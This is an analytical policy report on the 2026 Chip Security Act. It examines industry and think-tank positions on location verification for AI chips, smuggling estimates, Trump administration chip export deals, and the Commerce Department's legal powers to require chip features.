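Hyperscalers are likely to stay out of the debate over the Chip Security Act as it stood in June 2026. They can probably comply through attestation at a tolerable cost, so they have little reason to fight the bill. They also have little reason to back it against Nvidia, since it promises them neither chips nor licenses. Neoclouds outside the United States will probably split over the bill, depending on how much they need American approval and how much they earn from Chinese customers.

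The table gives the likely effects of four drafting choices, judging from these interests.

| Choice | Hyperscalers | Neoclouds outside the US | Enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep company attestation | Stay neutral | Benefit only if Commerce finds them reliable | Inspectors can concentrate on riskier owners |
| Exempt attesting companies from export licenses | Could become active supporters | Fall further behind unless they can qualify | BIS reviews fewer shipments in advance and relies more on attestations |
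| Require Nvidia's software for everyone | Likely to oppose | Little change for those already using it | Data is uniform, but Nvidia controls the system |
| Require a record of every cloud customer | Likely to oppose | Likely to oppose, above all those with Chinese tenants | BIS could investigate remote use as well as smuggling |

The license exemption is the most promising way to gain allies, because Microsoft has already supported a bill that contained one. But it would make governance features in the chips themselves harder to get. The companies that buy the most chips would comply through paperwork instead, so chip designers would have less reason to build a feature for everyone else. That may be acceptable for catching smugglers, since shell companies and resellers are a much more likely source of diverted chips than a data center that Microsoft runs itself.

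## What do research institutes and advocacy groups argue?

The proposal that has divided chipmakers and cloud companies came from think tanks and was originally much broader. In January 2024, the think tank CNAS proposed security hardware for AI chips that governments could eventually use to enforce rules about AI itself. By mid-2025, its researchers were mainly asking for a way to prove that a chip was not in China. The narrower idea appealed to people who disagree about how tightly to regulate AI and how many chips to sell abroad.

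### From AI governance to smuggling

In *Secure, Governable Chips*, a report CNAS (2024) released with IAPS, Onni Aarne, Tim Fist and Caleb Withers proposed that every high-performance data center AI chip carry a hardened security module. The module would stop the chip from working unless the chip had up-to-date firmware and, where required, a valid operating license. Governments would first use the module to enforce export controls. Later, they could use it to check developers' reports of large training runs or to enforce an international agreement. Fist told Knight that the system could also prevent a developer from deploying an AI model that had not passed a safety test.

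CNAS estimated that leading companies would need between 18 months and four years to make the hardware secure enough. It proposed rewarding them with market access instead of public money. For example, if a company built the features, the Commerce Department might promise not to extend export controls to new countries. CNAS also pointed out that the government could require the features without using them immediately. That is sensible preparation if the dangers of AI are growing, but it also gives opponents grounds to suspect that a modest first mandate would lead to a larger one.

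Some researchers kept working on the ambitious version. In August 2024, *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues) argued that advanced AI might need international governance and that new mechanisms on AI chips could help provide it. IAPS had singled out software-based timing checks as feasible and relatively cheap.

In *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* (CNAS, December 2024), Fist, Tao Burga and Vivek Chilukuri recommended country-level location verification, which they said companies could implement immediately, but called for more research on features for "higher-stakes applications". They said they did not advocate an at-will remote shut-off.

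CNAS published *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* in June 2025, a month after Cotton and Huizenga introduced their bills. The paper recommends six measures for catching smugglers, including location verification, rewards for whistleblowers, and an increase in BIS's budget from $191 million to $313 million.

The change was partly technical, since timing checks can run on existing chips. It was probably also political. In January 2025 President Trump revoked the executive order that required developers to report large training runs, so one of the original uses no longer had a US rule to enforce, but both parties were worried about chip smuggling.

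### How many chips do smugglers move?

With this narrower purpose, the case for a mandate depended much more on how much smuggling there was. The published estimates all suggest a serious problem but are very uncertain. The table gives each study's middle estimate, with its 90 percent range in brackets, as compiled in Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026). An H100-equivalent is the computing power of one Nvidia H100, so a newer and faster chip counts as more than one.

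| Estimate | Period | Chips | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 2024 | 136,000 (17,000 to 772,000) | 103,000 (13,000 to 599,000) |
| ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology | 2024–25 | 378,000 (191,000 to 1.01 million) | 452,000 (194,000 to 1.3 million) |
| Epoch AI | 2024–25 | 466,000 (211,000 to 1.09 million) | 663,000 (294,000 to 1.59 million) |

CNAS modeled two smuggling routes. In one, shell companies buy small quantities from resellers and ship them on. In the other, real cloud companies act as fronts and order much larger quantities. CNAS ran the model many times, varying the number of fronts and the size of their orders. As a rough check, it searched three Chinese online marketplaces and found 132 listings for restricted chips. The listings implied a stock of about 100,000 H100s, though CNAS called these data patchy and probably unreliable.

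Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, added up the chips that prosecutors and journalists say smugglers diverted and got almost 300,000 H100-equivalents. The Super Micro and Megaspeed cases account for nearly nine-tenths of that total, and most of the allegations remain unproven in court. Epoch's middle guess was that about 25 percent of smuggling is discovered, partly because researchers have found similar detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud.

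The estimate depends heavily on that guess. If all 300,000 had reached China, a detection rate of 80 percent would imply a total of 375,000, while a rate of 10 percent would imply 3 million. Epoch's range is narrower because Epoch discounts doubtful allegations and averages the result with a second estimate, based on the number of sellers in China and how much each sells.

The three studies broadly agree, but they share inputs, which makes their agreement weaker evidence. ChinaTalk started from the CNAS figure for 2024, and Epoch used CNAS's assumptions about Chinese sellers. Trade statistics provide a more independent check. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports. Smuggling could explain the gap, although countries' trade records also differ for reasons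 unrelated to smuggling.

Advocates often leave out the uncertainty. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, the Center for AI Safety's advocacy arm, cites 140,000 smuggled chips for 2024 in its endorsement of the bill. It gives no range, although the top of CNAS's range is about 45 times the bottom. None of these estimates shows how many chips a mandate would stop. Feldgoise told Tavenner that the added costs could deter some smuggling but that the amount was "unknowable".

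### The supporters' case

Security conservatives argue that the United States already has a rule it can't enforce. FDD Action's *H.R. 3447 / S. 1705, Chip Security Act* (2026) cites a Reuters report that the Chinese company DeepSeek trained its latest model on smuggled Blackwell chips. It also cites an estimate by Chris McGuire, a former US official, that the best American AI chips are about five times as powerful as Huawei's and will be seventeen times as powerful by 2027. If that is right, smuggled chips are worth far more to Chinese developers than domestic ones, and smugglers' profits should grow as the gap widens.

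Autumn Dorsey, then an analyst at the Heritage Foundation, made a more modest argument in *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem* (2026). Dorsey wrote that Nvidia already offered optional monitoring but that there was no "mandatory, standardized requirement to use it". Dorsey accepted that perfect security might be impossible but expected verification to make smuggling costlier and easier to detect. This argument is hard to refute because it holds even if the method has significant shortcomings, as CSET found. It does not settle whether the improvement would justify the cost.

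AI safety groups make much the same argument in public. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *Why America Needs the Chip Security Act* cites Chinese military power, surveillance of Uyghurs and American chips in Russian weapons as the reasons for the bill. Americans for Responsible Innovation, which also campaigns for AI safeguards, defended the GAIN AI Act on commercial grounds in 2025, warning about scarce supplies for American buyers.

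The Foundation for American Innovation supports the bill because it wants more exports. In July 2025 it called location verification essential to the "aggressive diffusion" of American AI technology around the world. It also suggested that a firmware update might locate chips Nvidia had already exported, which would help address past smuggling as well as cover future sales.

The six companies that wrote to Congress on June 18, 2026 share the interest in exports, but they do not sell chips. NBC News described the companies, which include GeoComply, Multibeam and Fortaegis, as specialists in tracking international shipments of sensitive technologies. GeoComply usually checks that services such as the betting company FanDuel reach customers only in permitted places. Its chief executive, Kip Levin, said verification would let honest buyers prove compliance and give policymakers "the confidence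 to approve larger deals".

### The skeptics' case

The best business argument against a mandate is still that it could make foreign customers lose trust in American companies. Flynn (2026) made this argument to the Senate Banking Committee in June on behalf of ITI, in *Written Testimony of Mike Flynn*. Flynn said the European Union was already considering a proposal to assess its dependence on foreign cloud services because of fears of a US "kill switch". Flynn called such fears unfounded but expected a tracking law to strengthen them. In an earlier article for DQ India, Flynn objected that a draft of the bill raised the possibility of "workload verification", which could make foreign customers think the US government wanted to know what they were computing.

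These fears are plausible, but they existed before any mandate did. A law might make them worse, and rejecting the bill wouldn't remove them.

CSIS compared chips with the F-35 fighter jet, which Spain, Portugal and Switzerland have all backed away from or reconsidered buying, partly because they feared American control through its software. Cost and a wish for independence also played a part, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of built-in controls. CSIS expected chip companies in Europe and Israel to benefit from similar doubts, though not necessarily because their products were better. But customers who need the fastest chips can switch to a more neutral supplier only if it makes them.

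The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a market-oriented institute, introduced its July 2025 panel *Geofencing AI Chips* by warning that policy-driven chip features have "a checkered past" and could speed a shift to foreign suppliers. The panel included Fist, one of the main proponents of chip governance features. The American Action Forum, a center-right think tank, also worries that foreign companies will fill gaps left by American controls. But its *Beyond Chips* concedes the supporters' central factual point, that smuggling continues mainly because enforcers can't track chips at scale.

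Most skeptics would rather strengthen BIS. Liz O'Bagy of TechNet argued that the agency has enough legal authority but lacks money, expertise and intelligence. O'Bagy described the Chip Security Act as requiring tracking mechanisms in chips, but this description overlooks the audits that later versions of the bill allow. Flynn endorsed increasing BIS's budget by $215 million, or about 90 percent. CSIS wanted new rules for cloud computing and voluntary verification that would give participating companies easier access to American technology.

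Congress could provide both a stronger BIS and verification, as CNAS recommended in 2025, so it doesn't have to choose between them. It would be more useful to know which would catch more smugglers for the next million dollars, but neither side has published a good comparison. CSET compared timing checks with inspections, but not with hiring more investigators.

Another doubt concerns export controls themselves. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) argued that they would not, on their own, stop China from developing advanced AI. David Feith of the Hudson Institute, who testified at the same Senate hearing as Flynn, instead called export controls important to preserving America's technological and security advantages (*Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on Banking, Housing, and Urban Affairs*, 2026). Both can be right, because controls may slow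 China without stopping it. In that case, the value of catching smugglers depends on how much a delay is worth.

### Would verification allow more exports?

Supporters' most ambitious claim is that tracking chips would let the United States sell more of them. According to the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, BIS now faces "an impossible choice" between restricting sales broadly, which hinders smuggling but sends buyers to Chinese suppliers, and approving more sales, which allows more smuggling. The Fund argues that with location verification, BIS could approve more sales and investigate the chips that go missing.

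This works only if fear of smuggling is what holds sales back. Some evidence suggests it is. In December 2024 CNAS warned that countries where smuggling occurred might face restrictions next, and in November 2026 BIS began requiring licenses for advanced chips going to Malaysia and four other countries. But the Commerce Department has also approved large sales to buyers in China itself, so the government isn't deciding exports mainly on the risk of diversion. Similarly, Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment told Transformer in 2025 that location verification makes sense only if Washington still wants to restrict China's access to chips.

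Officials would also have to reward verification with easier licenses. The clearest precedent is a program that let approved foreign data centers import chips under a general authorization. rebuilding.tech's *Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips* notes that BIS made this authorization depend on the applicant's ability to verify that chips had stayed in the right country, and named timing checks as one way to do so. The program shows that BIS was willing to ease licensing in exchange for verification, but it is weak evidence about sales because it belonged to the Biden administration's January 2025 export framework, which the Trump administration abandoned that May.

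Even the original offer would not necessarily have let companies sell more chips. In CNAS's December 2024 example, chips with location verification would keep the existing presumption of approval for sale to the United Arab Emirates and Vietnam, while chips without it would face a presumption of denial. Companies would thus have kept sales they might otherwise lose. Whether this counts as allowing more exports depends on what BIS would have done without verification.

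The promised increase in sales is therefore most plausible in countries that BIS has restricted because of smuggling, rather than because Chinese companies might rent chips there, and where customers want American chips enough to accept monitoring. The increase is still mostly a prediction, but the Commerce Department could test it under BIS's November rules by approving verified shipments to Malaysia faster than others and publishing the results.

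### Why the coalition holds, and who pays for the arguments

The supporters can cooperate because the bill leaves most of their disagreements unresolved. It doesn't set how many chips America should sell, so Dorsey can insist that verification is no substitute for strict controls while the Foundation for American Innovation looks forward to wider exports. It also doesn't regulate AI models, so a conservative who would oppose an AI agreement can still back the bill to catch smugglers, while a safety group may hope that trusted ways of checking chips will one day help governments verify such an agreement.

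The arrangement could break down once Commerce starts writing rules. If the department offered easier licenses in return for verification, the coalition's export advocates would welcome this, but some security conservatives might see a loophole. Conservatives outside the coalition already disagree about the bill. In April, the Washington Examiner urged Congress to approve it in *Pass the Chip Security Act* (2026). In November, Tiahrt (2026) asked Congress to protect the AI chip industry by passing the defense bill without such additions, in *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA*, a column for the conservative site Townhall.

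Companies on both sides have a financial stake in a mandate. The members of ITI and TechNet include companies that would have to comply with one. On the other side, GeoComply invites customers to "Book a Demo" on its sales page, *Location verification for export controls*. How much tracking companies would gain depends on the mandate's details, because Nvidia gives away its own monitoring software. They would gain most if Commerce required an independent verifier, as CSET recommends.

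The research groups' interests are less direct. CNAS disclosed that Fathom and DALHAP Investments supported its December 2024 paper, with DALHAP's support coming through the RAND Corporation. CNAS says that it doesn't lobby or take institutional positions. FDD Action lobbies, and as a 501(c)(4) organization it doesn't have to name its donors publicly. Transformer, which quoted James Petrie of the Future of Life Institute on the feasibility of tracking, disclosed that the institute donates to its publisher.

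Much of the supporters' work also comes from the same few researchers. Fist co-wrote all three CNAS papers and promoted the idea from the Institute for Progress. Erich Grunewald of IAPS worked with Fist on the smuggling estimate and with Bruna Avellar on the 2026 guide to verification methods. Their repeated involvement gives the proposal unusual technical depth, but it also means that a lawmaker who hears the same case from CNAS, IAPS and the Institute for Progress has heard fewer than three independent opinions.

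## Does a White House that trades chip access for concessions help or hinder a mandate?

President Trump's administration has approved chip sales that earlier rules blocked, and in July 2025 it recommended exploring location verification, which some advocates expect to permit more exports. But it helped defeat the GAIN AI Act that year, and by August 2026 news reports said it opposed the Chip Security Act and its two companion bills. Much of the explanation is transactional chip policy, in which the government exchanges permission to export for revenue, investment or diplomatic gains. Officials who make such deals have a reason to want traceable chips, but also to resist any law that fixes the terms in advance.

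### From a general rule to separate deals

In January 2025, a week before leaving office, the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which set terms for AI chip exports to the whole world. It gave 18 close allies nearly unrestricted access, kept the barriers against China and other countries under arms embargoes, and capped sales to most of the rest, usually at the equivalent of about 50,000 Nvidia H100s per country through 2027. Data center companies could avoid the caps by qualifying for advance approval.

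On May 13, 2025, two days before companies had to comply, BIS announced that it would rescind the rule and not enforce it in the meantime. The agency said the rule would have burdened companies and damaged relations with dozens of countries by giving them second-tier status. Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates still needed licenses under older rules, but they could now negotiate their own terms.

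While Trump was visiting the Gulf that week, Humain, a Saudi state-backed AI company, announced that it would buy 18,000 Blackwell chips, and the Emirates and the United States announced a huge data center campus in Abu Dhabi. The Commerce Department said the Emirates had agreed to invest in American data centers at least as large and powerful as their own. Reuters reported a preliminary agreement to let the Emirates import 500,000 advanced chips a year. The first approvals were much smaller. In November 2025 Commerce authorized Humain and the Emirati company G42 to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 Blackwell chips each, provided they met security and reporting requirements that Commerce did not detail in its announcement.

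Some members of Congress who distrusted chip sales to China tried to shape the Gulf deals rather than stop them. John Moolenaar, the chair of the House select committee on China, proposed a security framework for sales to the Emirates, according to Axios' *Congress blinks on AI and China national security fears* (2025).

### Selling to China for a share of the revenue

In April 2025 the Trump administration stopped sales of the H20, Nvidia's weaker chip for China, by requiring a license for them. It reversed that decision in July, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick linked the reversal to negotiations over Chinese rare-earth magnets. In August Trump confirmed that Nvidia would pay the government 15 percent of its H20 revenue from China. He had first asked for 20 percent. AMD accepted the same terms for a comparable chip.

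The legal basis was doubtful because the Constitution forbids taxes on exports and the Export Control Reform Act bars fees for license applications. In its results later that month, Nvidia said officials expected to receive 15 percent or more but had not published a regulation requiring the payment.

The next deal covered a much better chip, the H200, which is one generation behind Blackwell. Trump announced in December 2025, after a summit with Xi Jinping, that approved Chinese customers could buy it and that the United States would receive 25 percent. This time the administration collected the money as an import duty, which was possible because the chips passed through the United States on their way to China, according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026). The duty probably avoided the constitutional ban on export taxes, or at least made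 a challenge harder.

Trump promised that the sales would protect national security but didn't explain how. In early January, neither the White House nor the Commerce Department answered questions about the conditions (Axios, *GOP effort to thwart chip sales to China gains steam*, 2026). The details came within a week, in Trump's tariff proclamation on January 14 and a BIS rule on January 15 (Mills, *China Chip Export Controls Targeted by Nvidia and AMD*, 2026). The rule had BIS consider applications to sell the H200 and AMD's MI325X to China case by case instead of refusing them by default. Sellers had to check their customers, have a third party test the chips, and send China no more than half the volume they sold to American buyers.

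The deal produced little business at first. Commerce granted licenses in May 2026 and later extended them to more buyers, but deliveries were still negligible in mid-July (Li 2026, *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal*). The first substantial deliveries came in August, and Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips to China in the quarter that ended on October 25. If the 25 percent duty applied to the full amount, the government collected about $600 million.

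On November 17 Colette Kress, Nvidia's interim chief executive, said the company was no longer shipping those chips to China. She gave no reason and did not say whether the halt was permanent (Reuters, *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China*, 2026). Nvidia also left such sales out of its next forecast (Betz, *Nvidia halts China AI chip shipments despite US approval*, 2026). The halt was Nvidia's decision, not a change in US policy. The government still allowed H200 sales case by case in early December, Faisal reported, so Nvidia could presumably resume them without asking Congress.

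### The AI Action Plan

In July 2025, between the H20 reversal and the revenue-sharing deal, the White House published *America's AI Action Plan*, its main statement of AI policy. The plan recommended that the Commerce Department, the White House science office and the National Security Council work with industry to explore "new and existing location verification features" on advanced AI chips. The aim was to make sure the chips were not in countries of concern. It also called for more monitoring of how buyers use chips in places with a high risk of diversion.

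In August 2025 Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, told Bloomberg that officials were discussing software or physical changes to chips that would make them easier to locate. But the plan recommended only that officials "explore" the idea, and it set no deadline and did not propose a law. It also recommended that the government export complete packages of American AI, including chips, models and software, to friendly countries.

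Bill Huizenga's office cited both the plan and the administration's technical help in support of the Chip Security Act. The help suggests that some officials thought the bill was worth making workable, but it isn't an endorsement. Federal agencies often help lawmakers fix the wording of bills that the White House has not approved and may later oppose.

An administration can favor governance features in chips and still oppose a law requiring them. Suppose officials are negotiating with a Gulf government that wants 50,000 chips. Without a mandate, they could demand timing checks, settle for inspections, or drop both in return for a larger investment in the United States. A mandate would require some safeguard, so officials could no longer trade it away. The June 2026 text of the Chip Security Act would leave them more freedom than most mandates, because the Commerce Department could choose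 the safeguard.

David Sacks, then Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, was one of three officials who signed the plan's introduction. But over the next six months he led the White House's resistance to the GAIN AI Act and spoke out against the AI Overwatch Act.

### Do deals make verification more attractive?

A government that approves more chip sales has more to explain if the chips go missing. If critics alleged that some of G42's chips had reached China, officials could use daily timing checks to show which chips were still responding from the Emirates. Without the checks, officials would have to rely on the buyer's word or send inspectors. A good record in one deal would also make the next one easier to defend in Congress.

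This argument fits sales to the Gulf much better than sales to China. If BIS has licensed an H200 for a data center in Shenzhen, a location check that finds it there reveals no violation. The worry is that the Chinese military might use the chip, which a location check can't detect. The H200 deal included a partial exception. Each Chinese company was allowed up to 100,000 chips but had to keep most of them outside the mainland, according to *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026). Timing checks could help show whether the companies obeyed that limit.

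| Deal | What Washington sought | Safeguards made public | What a location check could add |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humain and G42, 2025 | Investment and closer security ties | Security and reporting requirements, without details | Evidence that the chips stayed in the Gulf |
| H20, August 2025 | 15 percent of revenue | None linked to the payment | Little, because China was the approved destination |
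| H200, December 2025 | 25 percent, collected as a duty | Third-party testing, customer checks and a volume cap | Little inside China; more for chips that had to stay abroad |

None of the published terms required location verification, even though the administration had recommended exploring it. The omission is understandable for the H20 and H200 but harder to explain for the Gulf, where the feature would have been useful and buyers badly wanted American chips. The unpublished conditions may include it, but if so, keeping them secret loses much of the political benefit, because Congress and the public can't see that the chips are being checked.

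The revenue share also weakens the argument, because a government that takes a quarter of each sale shares some of the seller's interest in keeping customers happy. If a Chinese buyer refused chips with tracking software, the Treasury would lose money along with Nvidia. $600 million is a small sum for the federal government, but officials also presented the payments as proof that the deals were good for the country.

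### Do fixed rules get in the way of deals?

The clearest evidence that such deals hinder a mandate is the White House's opposition to the GAIN AI Act, which would have put American chip buyers ahead of Chinese ones. In September 2025 the administration worried that the bill would undermine its plan to spread American technology worldwide and conflict with recent deals on chip sales to China, according to Akin Gump's *White House Pushes Back on GAIN AI Act* (2025). Two months later, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2025), the White House's legislative office joined AI adviser David Sacks's campaign against the bill, and officials called important lawmakers, including House Majority Leader Steve Scalise, to tell them to oppose it.

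The same pattern appeared a few weeks later. Brian Mast introduced the AI Overwatch Act in December 2025, after Trump had approved the H200 sales. The bill would give Mast's House Foreign Affairs Committee and the Senate Banking Committee 30 days to block export licenses, according to Reuters' *House GOP Pushes Bill to Control AI Chip Shipments to China* (2026). Sacks shared a post complaining that the bill "handicaps Trump's ability to strategically position the USA favorably against China" and added, "Correct," according to Roll Call's *Chip export bill advances in House Foreign Affairs* (2026).

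There is a serious case for this kind of discretion. Officials argued that Chinese companies running on American chips would depend on the United States instead of Huawei. A president who wants rare-earth magnets from Beijing also needs something to offer in return, and Chinese negotiators know the president cannot offer chips if a statute forbids the sale.

Discretion also benefits companies that can reach the president, and they have good reason to prefer decisions they can ask him to change. Reuters noted that the H200 decision followed months of lobbying by Jensen Huang. In late September 2026, Nvidia and AMD were pressing the White House and senior Commerce officials to get chip provisions out of the defense bill, according to Politico reporting that Mills summarized. Huang and AMD's chief executive, Lisa Su, had attended a state dinner for Xi the week before. At a news conference during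 Xi's visit, Elizabeth Warren said that Congress should set AI export policy by law rather than leave it to talks with technology executives at the table, Roll Call reported.

But the GAIN AI and Overwatch Acts limited sales, while the Chip Security Act does not determine who may buy a chip. It would restrict the president less directly, through a rulemaking deadline and limits on waivers. Verification could also produce unwelcome information. If several thousand chips in a friendly country stopped responding to verification checks a month before a summit, officials would find the problem harder to ignore than if there had been no checks.

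Even under a mandate, an administration could offer a foreign government lighter checks in return for investment, because Commerce could accept different methods in different regions. This would be legal as long as the method could still show that chips had not gone to a country of concern. But if a friendly government got annual audits while its neighbors had to accept timing checks, smugglers would have an obvious reason to move their shell companies to the friendly country.

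Deal-making has also strengthened support for legislation in Congress. The H200 decision prompted Mast's bill, and the Chip Security Act later entered the Senate's defense package alongside it. The Chip Security Act predates both China deals, so they can't explain why lawmakers wanted it, but they do help explain why some Republicans became willing to limit their own president's choices. In *After Jensen Huang's Testimony, Can Washington Stop AI Chip Smuggling?*, Chris McGuire, now at the Council on Foreign Relations, described the Overwatch Act's ban on Blackwell sales as "preventing future backsliding" (McGuire, 2026). So far, the deals seem to have made the executive branch less willing to accept a mandate and Congress more willing to impose one.

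### What the White House has said about the 2026 bills

The most direct report of the administration's position is *Right-leaning US groups push chip curbs* (Chalfant, 2026), published on August 27. Chalfant wrote that the White House and the technology industry opposed the Chip Security, Overwatch and MATCH Acts, but did not name an official or separate the objections to each bill. The distinction between bills matters because the administration has much clearer reasons to oppose the Overwatch Act, which would limit the president's power to approve sales, than to oppose chip tracking.

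The White House's formal statement on the defense bill provides almost no evidence of its views on the chip measures, because the statement was about the House bill and the measures were in the Senate's package. The Office of Management and Budget's eight-page *Statement of Administration Policy* (2026), issued on July 21, does not mention chip export controls or threaten a veto.

The statement is more useful as a guide to what this White House dislikes. The White House strongly opposed provisions that would restrict the president's decisions on troop deployments and delay changes to military commands, and it opposed limits on naming bases. But it welcomed provisions that wrote Trump's own actions into law, and it asked for more power to review foreign investment. The Chip Security Act has elements of both. It would give Commerce a new enforcement tool and carry out part of the AI Action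 Plan, but it would also order the department to use that tool by a deadline.

When Democrats attacked the administration's record in September, White House spokesperson Kush Desai replied that it had "implemented the most rigorous export control regime in modern history". In the remarks Roll Call quoted, Desai took no position on the pending bills. The administration tightened its own rules in November, while Trump publicly backed Huang's return to Nvidia. Nash (2026), in *Trump Just Got Handed a Warning From Both Parties*, described growing demands from Republicans and Democrats for tougher limits on sales to China.

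Officials have disagreed about chip sales. The Wall Street Journal reported in November 2025 that Lutnick, Secretary of State Marco Rubio and trade representative Jamieson Greer had advised Trump against letting Nvidia sell Blackwell chips to China. Trump did not approve those sales, but he allowed H200 sales a few weeks later. Public disagreement about location verification is harder to find. Kratsios spoke favorably of the feature and Sacks attacked laws that limited sales, but those positions are compatible. The closest thing to a split over the Chip Security Act is that some officials helped draft it while the White House reportedly opposed it.

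### A veto threat, silence or an endorsement

As of December 7, 2026, the administration does not appear to have publicly threatened to veto the defense bill over the chip provisions. A threat would matter most before negotiators release the final text, while they could still remove the provisions to protect the rest of the bill. A threat could also be private. In 2025 officials worked against the GAIN AI Act by phone. On December 9, after negotiators had left the act out, the White House wrote in its *Statement of Administration Policy* (2025) that it "strongly supports" passage of the final bill.

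Once both chambers have passed the bill, a threat would be harder to carry out, because Trump would have to veto the whole defense bill and Congress might override him, as it did in 2020. Talking Points Memo's *Why Republicans Joining Dems in Pledges to Go After Chip Export Controls* (2026) reported on November 24 that tighter export controls might have a veto-proof majority, which would take 290 votes in the House if every member voted. The narrow July vote on the House defense bill is a poor guide to whether those votes exist, since much of the opposition had nothing to do with chips. In the same report, Republican senator Kevin Cramer acknowledged that interest among Republicans might fade if Trump pressed them to drop the legislation.

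The president could block a bill that arrives late in the session without facing an override. He has ten days, not counting Sundays, to sign or veto a bill. An unsigned bill then becomes law if Congress is still in session, but dies if Congress has adjourned for good (a pocket veto). The current Congress ends on January 3, 2027, so a defense bill that reached Trump after about December 22 could die this way. Lawmakers who expect a fight over the chip provisions therefore have a reason to finish early.

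Silence from the White House is less of an obstacle, because it lets Republicans vote for the provisions without openly defying Trump and lets the White House keep negotiating over the wording. Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026) suggested on December 3 that the president "may have no choice but to bargain" with Congress. On the Chip Security Act, the White House's obvious requests would be an easier waiver, longer deadlines or a "may" in place of a "shall". Trump could accept a bill with those changes and still take credit for stopping smugglers.

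Trump's endorsement might not add many votes in Congress, where the Chip Security Act already has broad support. It would matter more to the Commerce Department, which would have to recommend the safeguards and write the rule. Officials who knew the president wanted working location checks could risk disappointing Nvidia or a Gulf government. If Trump signed the defense bill but said nothing about chip security, the department could meet its deadline by accepting company attestations, and the White House could continue to negotiate its chip deals much as before.

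## Could the Commerce Department require chip features without a new law?

The Commerce Department could probably require governance features in chips that leave the United States without a new law. Existing law lets it attach conditions to export licenses and require measures that help companies comply with export controls, and a location check fits either description. BIS, the department's export-control bureau, has issued several major chip rules since 2023, but none of them appears to require a governance feature. Its newest rule, which took effect on November 19, 2026, requires licenses for many more sales, giving BIS more chances to ask for location checks if the administration wants them.

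### Powers under the Export Control Reform Act

The 2018 act, which now forms part of the U.S. Code's *Title 50—War and National Defense*, gives the commerce secretary a long list of duties and powers. Several could support a location requirement:

- requiring licenses and imposing conditions on the US or foreign companies that receive them
- requiring "measures for compliance" with export controls, and any information needed to carry them out
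- requiring identification of controlled items "to the extent feasible"
- creating exceptions to license requirements

The list ends by allowing any other necessary action that the law doesn't prohibit. None of these provisions mentions chip features, but a timing check would help a company comply with a limit on where a chip may go, and the signed reply would identify the chip. An opponent could answer that the same act tells the president to maintain American technological leadership and seek other governments' cooperation. Those goals might affect what a rule says, but they are too general to prevent the department from issuing it.

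The powers cover only exports, reexports from one foreign country to another, and in-country transfers, which BIS's *Transfer (in-country)* (2016) defines as a change in an item's use or user "within the same foreign country". They don't cover selling a finished chip in California for use there. McGuire points out that companies therefore don't need a license to sell AI chips to Aivres, the US affiliate of Inspur, a Chinese server maker on a US trade blacklist. BIS could set conditions if Aivres later wanted to ship the chips abroad, but it couldn't use its export powers to require a feature when the chips are sold domestically.

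The strength of BIS's legal case also depends on the feature's purpose. BIS would have a strong case for requiring a feature that checked whether a chip had stayed in Malaysia. It would have a weaker case for one that reported whether an American developer had tested an AI model for safety, because that has little to do with exports.

The table shows how the limits apply to some typical sales under the rules in force since November 19.

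| Sale | License needed? | How BIS could require a location check |
|---|---|---|
| A Singaporean company buys chips for a data center in Singapore | Yes | A condition on the license |
| An American company ships chips to its own data center in Malaysia | Usually not, if the exporter files reports | New terms for the exemption |
| A German company buys chips for a data center in Germany and has no large Chinese customers | Usually not | A general rule |
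| The US affiliate of a Chinese company buys chips for use in California | No | BIS would need a new law |

In the German case, BIS could impose a license requirement and then waive it for chips with an accepted location check. This is legally straightforward, but it would at least partly revive the worldwide license requirement of the abandoned AI Diffusion Rule.

### The 2023 request for technical ideas

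BIS came closest to proposing a chip feature of its own in October 2023, when it asked the public for ways to stop buyers from combining large numbers of chips to train the most powerful AI models. The request was part of *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), a rule that tightened the chip controls. BIS's example was a product with up to 256 AI chips that could exchange data quickly with one another but could send or receive no more than 1 gigabyte per second outside the group. Each device would use a cryptographic signature to prove its identity to the others, and tamperproof hardware would hold the keys. The slow outside connection would make it impractical to join many such products together.

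This would have been an incentive rather than a mandate. Companies that built the feature could have sold the chips without the controls that otherwise applied. BIS asked for designs that would be hard to circumvent, estimates of the time and cost of bringing them to market, and evidence that customers would buy them.

In *FLI Response to BIS*, Chaudhry and Klein (2024) replied for the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from technology. They recommended a pilot program and asked BIS to consider requiring secure enclaves, protected areas of a processor that even the machine's owner can't read. The institute and a startup, Mithril Security, had used enclaves to let the owner of an AI model meter its use on someone else's hardware and switch it off. But the demonstration ran on Intel's general-purpose processors, and Chaudhry and Klein acknowledged that it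 wasn't ready for use because of slow performance and possible hardware attacks. The demonstration was evidence that the idea could work, but BIS had asked for a feature that a determined buyer couldn't defeat, with a price and a delivery date.

No later BIS rule appears to have adopted the cluster limit. BIS made the request to learn whether it could safely let more chips into restricted countries, while the Chip Security Act is meant to catch chips that go there illegally.

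### Relying on companies to check their customers

BIS has mostly told companies to check their buyers more carefully instead of requiring chip features. The October 2023 rule added five warning signs to its guidance for exporters. One was a customer whose past marketing advertised the ability to make advanced chips. In May 2025 BIS published further guidance on spotting diversion. *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) applied the same approach to companies that make and package chips, to help them avoid making restricted chips for the wrong customers.

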